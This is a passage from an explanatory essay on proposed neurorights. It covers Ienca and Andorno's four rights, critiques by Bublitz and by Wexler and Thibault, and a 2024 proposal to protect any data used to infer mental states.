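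"Neurorights" are proposed rights that would protect the mind and brain specifically. Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed four in 2017: cognitive liberty (freedom to control one's own mind), mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. The best-known campaigner for neurorights is the neuroscientist Rafael Yuste, who co-founded the Neurorights Foundation and advised Chile's lawmakers.

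The practical case for them rests partly on what companies already do. In 2024, the foundation reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to their customers' neural data without meaningful limits. Supporters also argue that ordinary consent is too weak. Castillo Parrilla and colleagues mention workers, who may not feel free to refuse an employer, as well as children and older people with cognitive decline. They conclude that brain data should not be sold, even with the person's agreement.

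Jan Christoph Bublitz, a legal scholar, argued in 2022 that the proposed neurorights are poorly defined and that existing human rights, including privacy and freedom of thought, offer a better basis. New rights could weaken existing ones by implying that the existing ones never covered the mind. The GDPR gives this view some support, since it covers the Brain2Qwerty recordings without mentioning the brain. The Emotiv case gives some support to both sides, since the court relied on Chile's new constitutional text and on existing rules about consent to research.

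Other skeptics doubt that present devices reveal much. Anna Wexler and Robert Thibault reviewed consumer EEG headsets in 2019 and questioned whether the devices could measure the mental states their makers advertised. Brain2Qwerty fits this view fairly well, because it mainly recovers finger movements even with a far better scanner and fully cooperative participants. This is a good reason to doubt claims that a headset can read thoughts, but a weaker reason to delay regulation, because an inaccurate device can still harm someone if an employer or insurer trusts its results.

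Companies can learn a lot about people without brain data. In 2013, Michal Kosinski and colleagues predicted personal traits using only Facebook Likes. Given one Democrat and one Republican, their model correctly identified which was which 85% of the time. No published result from MEG typing reveals anything as personal.

Patrick Magee, Ienca and the legal scholar Nita Farahany, who also campaigns for cognitive liberty, therefore argued in 2024 that laws limited to neural data are too narrow. They proposed protecting any data that companies use to infer mental states, including eye movements and heart rate. Such a rule would affect Meta more than one about brain scanners, because it would cover the wristband and glasses that people already wear. It could limit advertising based on those inferences while still letting volunteers contribute recordings to medical research.
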